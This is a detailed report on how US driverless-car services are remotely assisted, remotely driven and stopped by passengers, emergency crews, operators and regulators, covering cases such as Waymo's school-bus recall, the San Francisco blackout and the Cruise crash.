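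The update does not seem to have ended the problem. The NTSB began investigating another Austin case, from 25 March 2026 (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymos to review whether the recall's remedy had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

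The review may have to distinguish cars that misjudge a bus on their own, which need better software, from cars that follow a remote worker's wrong answer, which need better remote assistance. An update that made cars more cautious could shift some errors from the software to the workers by sending them more questions about buses. The NTSB's final report should help settle which fault occurred in the Austin cases. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the report would take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest.

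### Moving the car from a distance

Tesla gives its remote staff more power than the other six companies do. Its taxi service in Austin accepts requests for help from riders as well as from the car's system. A worker can talk to the rider, suggest a path, change the destination, lock or unlock the doors, restart the car's computers or move the car a short distance forwards or backwards.

If none of this works, the worker may drive the car directly. Tesla's letter describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for an employee or a firefighter. The worker can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and the driving system grants access, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says that the car must be stopped before the worker takes control, which is slightly stricter, and that the car first checks the quality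 of the connection and the health of its systems.

Waymo has a much narrower tool. If a car has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained worker in the United States can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. By February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. A person who decides when a stopped car rolls forward is doing something close to remote driving, although Waymo says it has no remote drivers. At 2 mph, a car that has to roll 15 metres to clear the lane needs about 17 seconds, and traffic approaching at 65 mph covers nearly 500 metres in that time.

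At the other companies, a car that rejects every suggestion has to stay where it is until someone reaches it. Patrick Rabbitt, deputy chief of operations at San Francisco's fire department, told city supervisors that remote workers sometimes cannot move a stalled Waymo and that his crews then have to move it themselves (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). That is a good argument for allowing some remote driving at walking pace. The arguments against it concern delay and security, and their strength depends heavily on how fast the worker may drive.

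### Why delay matters more to a remote driver

At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres a second, a vehicle travels about 3.4 metres during a delay of 250 milliseconds. The table uses latency figures that the companies gave Markey's office. Each figure is for one direction only, so a worker's response to an image reaches the vehicle after two such delays plus the time the worker takes to think.

| Connection | One-way delay | Distance at 30 mph |
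|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, usual range | 100 to 140 ms | 1.3 to 1.9 m |
| Waymo, workers in the United States, median | 150 ms | 2.0 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 2.7 m |
| Waymo, workers in the Philippines, median | 250 ms | 3.4 m |
| Motional, car to worker | 300 ms | 4.0 m |
| Motional, worker to car | 80 ms | 1.1 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 4.5 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 6.7 m |

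Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures. The gap matters more in Tesla's case, because its workers can drive.

A remotely driven car travels further before stopping because the image takes time to reach the driver and the command takes time to reach the car. If these delays are *t*₁ and *t*₃, the driver's reaction time is *t*₂, the car's speed is *v* and its braking rate is *a*, the stopping distance is *v*(*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃) + *v*²/2*a*. Suppose the delay is 250 milliseconds each way, the driver reacts in one second and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 mph, the car stops in about 33 metres, compared with 26 for a driver in the seat. From 10 mph it needs about 8 metres, compared with 6, and from 2 mph about 1.4 metres.

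Tesla's speed limit is therefore the main safeguard in remote driving. Even at 10 mph, a remote driver could not stop in time for a child who steps out 5 metres ahead, so the car's own braking would have to prevent the collision. The delay also makes steering less accurate, because a driver who sees the effect of each correction half a second late tends to turn the wheel too far. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

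Nobody has set an equivalent threshold for remote assistance, and it would be hard to justify one in milliseconds. The car is usually stopped or moving slowly when it sends a request. If the worker takes eight seconds to study the scene and answer, a delay of 250 milliseconds each way adds only half a second. A cyclist could arrive in that time even with a fast connection, so the car has to check every answer against the current scene.

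Markey's office and Waymo also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argued that network routing matters more, and pointed out that its US centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replied that latency to the Philippines is two-thirds higher. Both points are correct, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a worker answering requests from stationary cars. A car driven remotely at 30 mph would travel an extra 1.3 metres during the added delay each way between car and driver.

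### How many cars can one worker serve?

Waymo told Markey that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per worker. The workers only answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously, so whether 70 is enough depends on how often requests come in and how long each one takes to answer.

If *A* workers serve *N* cars and each request takes *s* seconds, staff can answer at most 3,600*A*/(*sN*) requests per car per hour. Waymo has not published *s*. If it is 30 seconds, each worker can answer 120 requests an hour and all 70 can answer 8,400. With the whole fleet on the road, that is 2.8 requests per car per hour, or one every 21 minutes. If each request takes a minute, the limit falls to 1.4 per car per hour.

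Waymo also reported about 400,000 paid trips and 4 million miles a week. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 workers answering continuously all week could handle about 1.4 million requests. That is 3.5 per trip, or one every 2.8 miles. On an average day, the staff looks sufficient unless the cars need an answer every few miles. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of this capacity it uses without knowing the actual rate of requests.

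Real capacity is lower, because workers can answer only the types of question Waymo has certified them for. Demand also rises and falls over the day. The figures date from February 2026, when Waymo served six cities; it now serves 15. The company expects its staffing needs to grow more slowly than its mileage, because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

A shared pool of workers can handle random variation, since a busy ten minutes in Phoenix will often coincide with a quiet ten minutes in Atlanta, but it copes badly when one event makes hundreds of cars send requests together. If a storm raises the flow to 200 requests a minute and 70 workers can clear 140, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After 20 minutes, 1,200 requests are waiting and a new one will take more than eight minutes to reach a worker, even though the staff is only 30 per cent short. Zoox told Markey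 that it watches how busy its workers are, and that it will call in more staff or take taxis out of service if necessary. Taking taxis out of service works faster than training new workers, but only if the company does it before the cars are stuck.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo faced a surge of this kind on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent requests for a worker to confirm that they could go.

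The cars operated fairly well at first. As the evening went on, they sent more confirmation requests and the backlog grew. Cars waiting in the road for responses added to the congestion. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the trouble came from the scale of the blackout combined with the system's caution at fully dark junctions, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

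City officials cited Waymo data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Other accounts refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car may have stopped several times. The cars crossed 7,000 dark signals, or about four or five for each long stop.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing one car to proceed does not help if another Waymo is waiting in front of it, so staff may have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote assistance system treats every car separately.

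People who tried to override the cars by telephone met the same shortage of staff. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), from the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. Staff and tow trucks had to retrieve more than 60 cars, and first responders moved at least two themselves.

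Waymo eventually suspended the service and directed its cars to pull over. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software had not obviously failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. That seems fair, but the software also contributed to the problem by continuing to request confirmation at junctions when staff could no longer respond promptly.

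The power cut also complicates the companies' assurance that their cars don't need remote help to be safe. Waymo reported no crashes at the dark junctions, but many of its cars could not continue promptly without an answer from remote staff, and a stationary car can endanger people who are waiting for an ambulance.

Waymo has since updated its cars with information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also told supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and now ranks problems by urgency. The software change will probably help more in another blackout, because cars will send fewer requests to remote workers. In an earthquake or a flood, cars would need help with different problems, and the city would depend on the extra staff. At the March hearing, Waymo would not say how many extra staff it had hired or commit to connecting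 its software to the city's alerts about areas to avoid.

### Security of the remote link

The connection that lets a worker help a car could also let an intruder interfere with it. Markey warned in his original letter that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026).

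That description goes too far for the companies that only give advice. Aurora designed its system without remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, so neither its staff nor an intruder could drive a lorry through the remote link. An intruder with a worker's account could still send false answers, and the Austin case shows that a false answer can be enough to send a car past a school bus. Waymo limits this risk by restricting each account to the functions its owner is certified to use, and by keeping crash response and other complex tasks in the United States.

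Tesla's remote driving is a more attractive target for an intruder. If the car itself enforces the safeguards against accidents, a thief with a stolen login would still need the car to be stationary and the driving system to grant access, and could not exceed 10 mph. Tesla also requires workers to prove their identity with a physical device before they connect, and they can connect only to cars that its software assigns to them.

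The companies describe fairly standard protections for the link. All except Aurora told Markey that they encrypt the data. May Mobility's system rejects expired commands, which stops an attacker from recording a genuine instruction and replaying it later. Zoox uses a private wireless network that only its own devices can join. A bill in Congress on driverless lorries would require manufacturers to have a plan for detecting and responding to false control commands, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*.

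Encryption does not stop an attacker from blocking the signal. The cars would then have to pull over or stop on their own, and if several hundred did so at once, they could obstruct a city much as they did during the San Francisco blackout in December. The blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A disaster can make cars need more help while cutting them off from the people who provide it. Waymo and Zoox both have backup centres in case they lose an office, but these don't help if the network around the cars fails.

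### What the companies would not disclose

The companies gave Markey different reasons for refusing to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its system, since the cars resolve most of them unaided. May Mobility objected that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could be misleading. Aurora replied that the frequency varies and that it has confidence in its procedures, while Tesla did not answer the question.

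May Mobility is right that a request to check for a dirty seat should not count the same as a request to find a way round a crash, but regulators could solve this by defining what to count. The most useful figures would be how many times per thousand miles a car stays put until a person answers, and how often the answer changes what the car does. Markey asked for something close to the second figure.

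Waymo listed its ratio of workers to vehicles as confidential, which is odd because the same letter gave both the size of its fleet and the number of workers on duty. Two weeks later, it also declined to give San Francisco's supervisors the ratio.

Only Waymo uses overseas workers, and Markey's office objected to this too. About half of Waymo's remote staff are in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence, and the company trains them in the road rules where its cars drive. Markey's office considers this inadequate because rules differ between countries. Buddy Carter, a Republican representative, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the practice, as Reuters reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Unfamiliarity with local rules is a more serious concern than the extra tenth of a second of latency. A foreign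 driver might not know to stop for school buses, for example. However, the only wrong answer investigators have described in detail came from a worker in Michigan.

On 31 March 2026, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He acknowledged that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. NHTSA's November query is narrower, since it concerns school buses and whether Waymo's recall worked. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey said in March that he was working on a bill to regulate remote assistance. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December.

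His older AV Safety Data Act, announced in January, would fill part of the gap by making companies report miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stoppages (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The public would then have a count of events like those in San Francisco, though not of the requests that staff answered in time. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a separate bill to stop driverless cars from impeding emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). A California bill addresses remote workers more directly. As of April, it would have set requirements for remote assistants, emergency response and manual override systems, with civil penalties for violations (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1246 (Cortese)*, 2026).

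## How a driverless car is stopped

A driverless car can stop itself, and its passengers, the emergency services, the operating company and the state can all stop it without driving it. Stopping the car is simpler than driving it, whether from inside or remotely. Getting it moving again is often harder than stopping it, which is a problem if it is blocking a fire engine.

### The automatic stop

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that brings a car to a minimal risk condition. A Level 4 system starts one when it detects a fault that prevents it from driving reliably, or when it is about to leave its operational design domain. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) lists widespread snow or ice on the road as one of the limits of that domain for the company's Jaguar taxis. A remote worker can also request the manoeuvre.

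The system can respond only to what it detects. In spring 2026, a software fault caused Waymos in San Antonio to keep driving into deeply flooded streets when they needed to stop (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*).

Once the manoeuvre begins, the car can stop in its lane, pull over to the kerb or shoulder, or drive on to somewhere safer, such as the next exit. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how a failing car will either move a safe distance from the active lanes, as far as practicable, or keep going until it can make a controlled stop. The rules leave the choice in each case to the company's software.

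That choice depends on which of two risks is smaller. Let *r*₁ be the risk per second of driving on with the fault and *t*₁ the time needed to reach a safer place. Let *r*₂ be the risk per second of standing in the lane and *t*₂ the time until somebody clears the car away. Driving on is safer if *r*₁*t*₁ is less than *r*₂*t*₂. Suppose a car on a 65 mph freeway is a mile, or 55 seconds, from the next exit, and a recovery crew would need 20 minutes to clear it. Driving on is then safer unless the fault makes each second of driving more than about 22 times as dangerous as a second of standing still. A dead side camera probably wouldn't do that, but failing brakes might. On a quiet 20 mph street, standing still is much less dangerous, so an immediate stop makes sense for more kinds of fault.

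The car also needs enough working equipment to carry out the manoeuvre. Waymo fits backup sensors, computers, steering and brakes. California requires companies to describe a last resort that brings the car to a controlled stop if the system cannot manage even the manoeuvre, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). This is needed because a car can keep moving after its driving system shuts down. In October 2021, rounding errors in the software of a Pony.ai test car caused its driving system to shut down, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

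Losing the data link is a different kind of fault, because the car can still drive. California requires companies to monitor the link continuously, to use a redundant network and to describe what the car will do if the link weakens or fails, but it does not prescribe the response. If every car stops when its link fails, a mobile phone outage could strand a whole fleet. If the cars drive on, the company cannot halt them, or help any that get stuck, until the link returns. Driving on seems reasonable in a brief outage, but in a longer one a car should probably park before it meets a problem it can't solve alone.

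### The Cruise crash

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but after a collision it can be more dangerous. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her and stopped, then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall the following month. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic. That would have been sensible after a side impact, since a car hit by another vehicle is safer at the kerb. But the system had not recognised that a person was under the car, and nobody could have corrected it in time. Even at walking pace, a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds, and a remote worker would have had to receive an alert,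 make sense of the picture and order a stop within that time.

Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so that they would stay put after a similar crash. Under the simpler rule in Waymo's guide, a car that detects a collision brakes to a full stop and immediately notifies staff. In the Santa Monica crash, the Waymo moved to the kerb only after a worker had called 911. On a freeway, a car that stays in its lane after a minor bump may be hit again. Still, a person should normally decide when the car moves, because it has a poor view of what is underneath it.

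The DMV withdrew Cruise's driverless permits amid claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never regained permission to run without a driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the taxi service.

### What a passenger can do

A Waymo rider can ask the car to pull over through the app or a screen in the cabin. The car then looks for a suitable place to stop, which may take seconds on a quiet street and minutes on a freeway. The rider can also talk to staff. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reported that an early Waymo design had a "Live Help" button on the ceiling for this. California requires a two-way link for passengers in trouble, but its 30-second limit on answering applies only to calls from emergency officials.

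A passenger can more reliably keep a stationary Waymo in place by opening a door, because the car will not drive itself while a door is open. Waymo describes this feature for rescuers, but it should work for anyone in the car. It doesn't help in a moving car, where opening a door is dangerous.

None of these controls makes a car drive away from danger. Late one night in May 2026, two vandals attacked a stationary Waymo in San Francisco while Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. A human driver might have reversed away, but Barmann reports that for about ten minutes, as the vandals shattered the windscreen, Watson could not sound the horn or get customer service to move the car.

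People in the street can also immobilise a driverless car on purpose, as activists in San Francisco did in 2023 by placing traffic cones on car bonnets. A passenger under attack therefore needs a way to override such interference. A "drive away" button would be hard to make safe, because the car might have to move towards the people around it. A working horn and a fast line to someone who can see the scene would be safer first measures.

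Other passengers use no controls because they are asleep. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) opens with Ditto Kasendar, who was riding home from a birthday party. The next thing he remembers is Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. Passengers in a Level 4 car are free to sleep, but someone looking through a window or a cabin camera may not be able to tell a sleeping rider from an unconscious one. Calling for help is then defensible, although every false alarm occupies a crew that somebody else may need.

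### Police officers and firefighters

An officer can stop a Waymo in traffic by driving behind it with lights flashing. According to Waymo's guide, the car should pull over somewhere safe and stay there until the traffic stop ends. It should also follow the usual signals from emergency workers. However, in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, Woodard (2026) describes a video, apparently from the Highway 280 incident, of a Waymo that did not follow them.

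Once the car has stopped, an officer can keep it there by opening a door, breaking a window first if necessary. The officer does not need Waymo's permission. The guide advises keeping a door open until someone has switched the car off or cut its 12-volt supply. It also advises putting chocks under the wheels, because a car can roll even when the driving system is inactive.

Driving the car out of the way takes longer. While the system is engaged, the gear selector, parking brake and start button do not respond. The officer has to contact Waymo's staff by ringing a hotline, scanning a code on a front window or pressing a button on the steering wheel, then ask them to authorise manual driving, and may have to prove their identity. The lock keeps passengers and thieves from taking the controls, but it also means that police need the company's consent to drive the car. If nobody can reach Waymo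 in an emergency, the guide tells crews to move the car by any appropriate means and warns that this will probably damage the sensors.

Officers sometimes have to drive the car themselves. After a fatal gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building, a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo that was blocking emergency crews. DeLatte (2026) reports this from body camera video in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*.

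Zoox's purpose-built taxi has no steering wheel, so nobody can drive it away this way. Zoox's (2025) guide for emergency crews lists its remote operators among those who can switch off autonomous mode. The vehicle also makes announcements, such as "The vehicle is about to move. Please stay back." These help because a firefighter standing beside a silent electric car has no other obvious way to know whether it's about to set off.

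California now sets time limits for the companies. Most come from a 2024 law, printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, that took effect on 1 July 2026. The limit on passing on police notices comes from the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Company's duty in California | Time limit | What has no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the emergency telephone line | 30 seconds | Moving the car |
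| Answer an emergency official using the car's voice link | 30 seconds | Moving the car |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes | Getting the cars out |
| Give an agency what it needs to start sending such orders | 30 business days | None |
| Pass a police notice of noncompliance to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority | Any penalty |

The person who answers must know the car's situation. The Assembly's paper explains that the DMV's rules also require remote assistants to be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop. Waymo's cars can reject advice about a route, but in California the company's staff must have a working stop command.

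The law is weaker on getting a car to move. It requires that staff be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, "or" make it move as the official directs. Read literally, this means a company that could only immobilise its cars would comply, although a fire crew whose engine is blocked needs the car moved. If a car has a manual override, the company must also give police officers and firefighters access to it and train them to use it.

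### Stopping a whole fleet

An operator can halt its own fleet because its software controls where the cars may go. Although a car can reject a suggested path, it must obey this order. It still needs a working link to receive the order and time to carry it out, and a car on a freeway may have to reach the next exit first. In May 2026, Waymo suspended all its freeway service after its cars had trouble in construction zones. The November ban also came after cars entered a construction closure, so whatever Waymo changed before resuming service was apparently not enough.

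Emergency officials can close an area to driverless cars by sending the company a message giving the location, for example by address or coordinates, and the duration of the order. Cars inside must leave and no others may enter, according to the California DMV. The company has two minutes to pass on the order. A car travelling at 25 mph covers more than 0.8 miles in that time, so it could be well outside the area when the official sends the message and inside before it receives the order. A car already half a mile inside would need another two minutes to get out at 15 mph on a clear road.

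The DMV can act against a fleet immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning that severe injury is substantially likely unless the DMV acts before completing an investigation. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The DMV's order stays in force in the meantime. For less urgent hazards, the DMV generally must give 30 days' written notice.

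Until April 2026, the department's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's taxis blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the department chose to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in the fleet. The crash that injured the pedestrian happened less than two months later. The department can now order such a cut, restrict the areas, roads, hours or weather in which a fleet operates, or require a person on board. These partial measures should make it easier to act early, because officials no longer have to choose between persuading a company and shutting down its service.

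### The Fourth of July strandings

Three days after California's new duties took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the Golden Gate Bridge. Crowds had come to watch fireworks launched from the bridge, which was closed to traffic. One witness saw about 20 Waymos stuck, and some needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Elsewhere, a Waymo carrying passengers drove over a lit firework, and an empty one caught fire. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

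The cars were not the only cause of the jam. Barmann (2026) points out in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people than expected had driven into the city. Uber's letter to the city blamed Waymos for several key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for riders. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also wrote that driverless cars had become immobilised in travel lanes and brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" for disrupting several of its vehicles.

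*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some Waymos idled for so long that their batteries ran out, and they blocked traffic for hours. Neither a remote worker nor a police officer can drive a car with no charge. Waymo's Jaguar cannot shift out of Park without 12-volt power, so the company recommends removing it on a flatbed truck. The truck would have had to get through the same traffic jam.

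Many people nearby also lost mobile phone service. Koopman told ABC7 that a stuck car can't get help without communications, and that Waymo has too few remote assistants to free 100 cars at once, the same shortage it had in the December power cut.

The new power to clear an area might not have helped. A company has 30 business days to set up the arrangement after an agency gives notice, so a city that gave notice on 1 July could have had to wait until mid-August. The law also defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence, and a fireworks display announced in advance hardly fits that definition. An order to leave also does little when a car is surrounded by stationary traffic.

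The effective override would have been to act hours earlier, keeping most of the cars away and sending the others to charge before their batteries ran low. Lurie asked the state for rules on driverless cars at major events and wanted Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served the Super Bowl and World Cup matches. That record shows that its cars can cope with some large crowds, but not what the company will do when the cars can't cope.

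### Do stopped cars block fire engines?

Complaints about driverless cars blocking emergency crews predate Waymo's recent expansion. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority told state regulators about 911 calls reporting driverless cars stopped in travel lanes for minutes to hours. By July 2026, the federal regulator NHTSA had identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*).

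When a human driver blocks a fire engine, a firefighter can shout at them, and most will move within seconds. With an empty Waymo, the crew may have to wait up to 30 seconds for an answer, identify themselves, get authorisation and spare someone to drive, which could easily take a minute or two even if everything works.

Nobody has a reliable count of how often driverless cars get stranded. The DMV used to learn about these cases from social media and news reports. Its new rules require companies to report each immobilisation, including how long it lasted, whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck within 50 metres. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if somebody had to retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then continues after receiving advice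 may therefore go uncounted. Many of the long stops during the December power cut would have been left out for this reason.

California will also start fining companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The 40-minute ambulance delay during the power cut would exceed that limit, but a fire can spread through a building in far less than 30 minutes. A fine that rose with each minute of delay would give companies more reason to clear a car quickly. San Francisco may add its own fines, which a city supervisor was pressing for in July (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*).

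Operators have responded most visibly by training first responders. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 in person, at over 150 agencies. It also offers a free online course on how its cars respond to emergency vehicles, how to approach a car and how to disconnect its battery, Smart Cities Dive reports. Training should save time at the roadside, but it leaves public crews to do part of the company's work. It is also least useful when the phone network fails, because a firefighter can still open a door to hold a Waymo in place but may have no way to get permission to drive it.

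## Driverless services in the United States and cars without steering wheels

A firefighter can drive a stranded Waymo away with the company's permission because the car still has a steering wheel and pedals. Waymo staff once sat at the wheel as safety drivers, ready to take over. US companies usually remove safety drivers in stages, and riders and remote staff cannot do everything a safety driver could. Zoox has gone further by leaving out the steering wheel and pedals, and federal regulators are rewriting their standards so that other companies can do the same.

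### Emptying the driver's seat

A company normally starts with a safety driver at the wheel and no passengers. It then lets employees ride, removes the safety driver, and opens the service to the paying public. Some companies add an intermediate stage, such as Motional, which ran its first driverless tests with a steward in the passenger seat who watched the route and could stop the car.

Uber's new taxis are going through these stages now. Uber abandoned its self-driving programme after the fatal crash in Tempe and a lawsuit over trade secrets, as Maxwell recounts in *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (2026). This time, Nuro supplies the driving system and Lucid builds the car, a large electric SUV called the Gravity. Uber will own and run the fleet.

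Nuro says that tests on public roads with safety drivers began in December 2025 and that selected Uber employees started riding in April 2026. Nuro also tested the cars without a driver on a closed course in Las Vegas, where it staged encounters with pedestrians and right-of-way violations, as Faisal reports in *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (2026).

On 24 November 2026, the companies announced that cars were driving on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. Employees will take the first driverless rides, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026), which summarises Nuro's announcement. The public launch, once due in 2026, is now planned for the first quarter of 2027. The tests cover Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, all well south of San Francisco. When California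 granted the permit, it limited the driverless cars to 45 mph, Electrek reported.

Without a safety driver, no one can override the car within about a second, during which a car at 45 mph travels about 20 metres. A rider in the Lucid Gravity will be able to contact support or ask the car to pull over. That request goes through Uber's screen to Nuro's system, which sets how quickly the car slows down. The car then divides the braking between its electric motors and hydraulic brakes. This process is fast enough for a rider who feels ill, but too slow for one who sees a cyclist the car has not detected.

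### How much testing is enough?

Test mileage alone can't show that a car is ready to drive without a safety driver. If a type of crash happens *r* times per mile on average, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3, so a company needs roughly 3/*r* miles without such a crash to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *r*.

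The United States has about one road death per 80 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars match that rate, a fleet would have to drive 240 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, 33 years. Police record roughly one crash every half a million miles, so the same fleet could show that it matches that rate in 75 days if it had no such crashes.

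These calculations also assume that the car is driving alone. During supervised tests, the safety driver prevents some crashes, so the company has to estimate what would have happened without the driver. Nuro used large-scale simulation alongside its road tests. This is reasonable, but it makes the decision to remove the safety driver depend heavily on the company's own models.

Nuro and its partners also plan to move quickly. The Gravity would go from its first driverless tests on public roads to paying customers in about four months at most. In San Francisco, Waymo took about 17 months to go from starting driverless rides for employees in March 2022 to receiving approval to charge the public for them in August 2023. Waymo spent part of that time waiting for regulators, and Nuro had earlier experience with driverless delivery vehicles, so the faster schedule is not necessarily reckless.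 But it leaves little time to encounter rare events such as a citywide power cut.

### Who is aboard in December 2026

In all 15 of its cities, Waymo carries only passengers, who can't use the steering wheel while the driving system is engaged.

Tesla's service differs between states. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car, and in January 2026 it began giving some rides without one. Kothari's *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch* counts Tesla among the few companies selling truly driverless rides. In California, however, Tesla is not on Faisal's November list of the six companies with permits to test without a driver. Its Bay Area rides therefore need a driver, who supervises the same Level 2 system that Tesla sells to car owners.

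Zoox's vehicles have four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Funk reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) that Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 and needed federal, state and local approval before it could charge. Kothari now lists Zoox among the paid services.

| Vehicle | Person aboard | What that person can do |
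|---|---|---|
| Waymo taxi | Passenger | Ask it to pull over, talk to staff, or hold a stopped car by opening a door |
| Tesla taxi in Austin, without an employee | Passenger | Ask it to pull over or ask staff for help |
| Tesla in the Bay Area | Driver | Steer or brake at any time |
| Zoox taxi | Passenger | Request a stop or talk to staff |
| Lucid Gravity in the Bay Area | Nobody yet; employees next | Ask it to pull over or contact support |
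| Lucid Gravity in Houston | Safety driver | Steer or brake at any time |
| Aurora lorry with an observer | Observer in the driver's seat | Watch; Aurora says the observer does not drive |

### The observers in Aurora's lorries

Driverless lorries in the United States operate mainly in Texas. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. About three weeks later, it put a person back in the seat at the request of PACCAR, which built the lorries. Aurora said that PACCAR was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, maintained that the lorry was safe without anyone in the seat and that the observer would not operate it. The automated driving system would still do everything, including pulling over.

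It is unclear what protection this arrangement offers. At 65 mph, a lorry covers 29 metres a second, so if a prototype part failed, an observer could help only if alert and free to grab the wheel at once. An observer with those duties is a safety driver and just as likely to lose concentration, while one who must leave the driving to the system can report a fault but can't prevent a crash. PACCAR may have wanted a person aboard while its parts were unproven, which is understandable, but the observer needs to know whether the job includes taking the wheel.

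Aurora planned to stop using the observer in 2026 by switching to lorries from another manufacturer, International. Kodiak, a rival, has run lorries with empty cabs since late 2024, carrying sand for an oilfield supplier on private roads in West Texas. Those roads have far less traffic than an interstate, so an emergency stop there is less likely to cause another crash.

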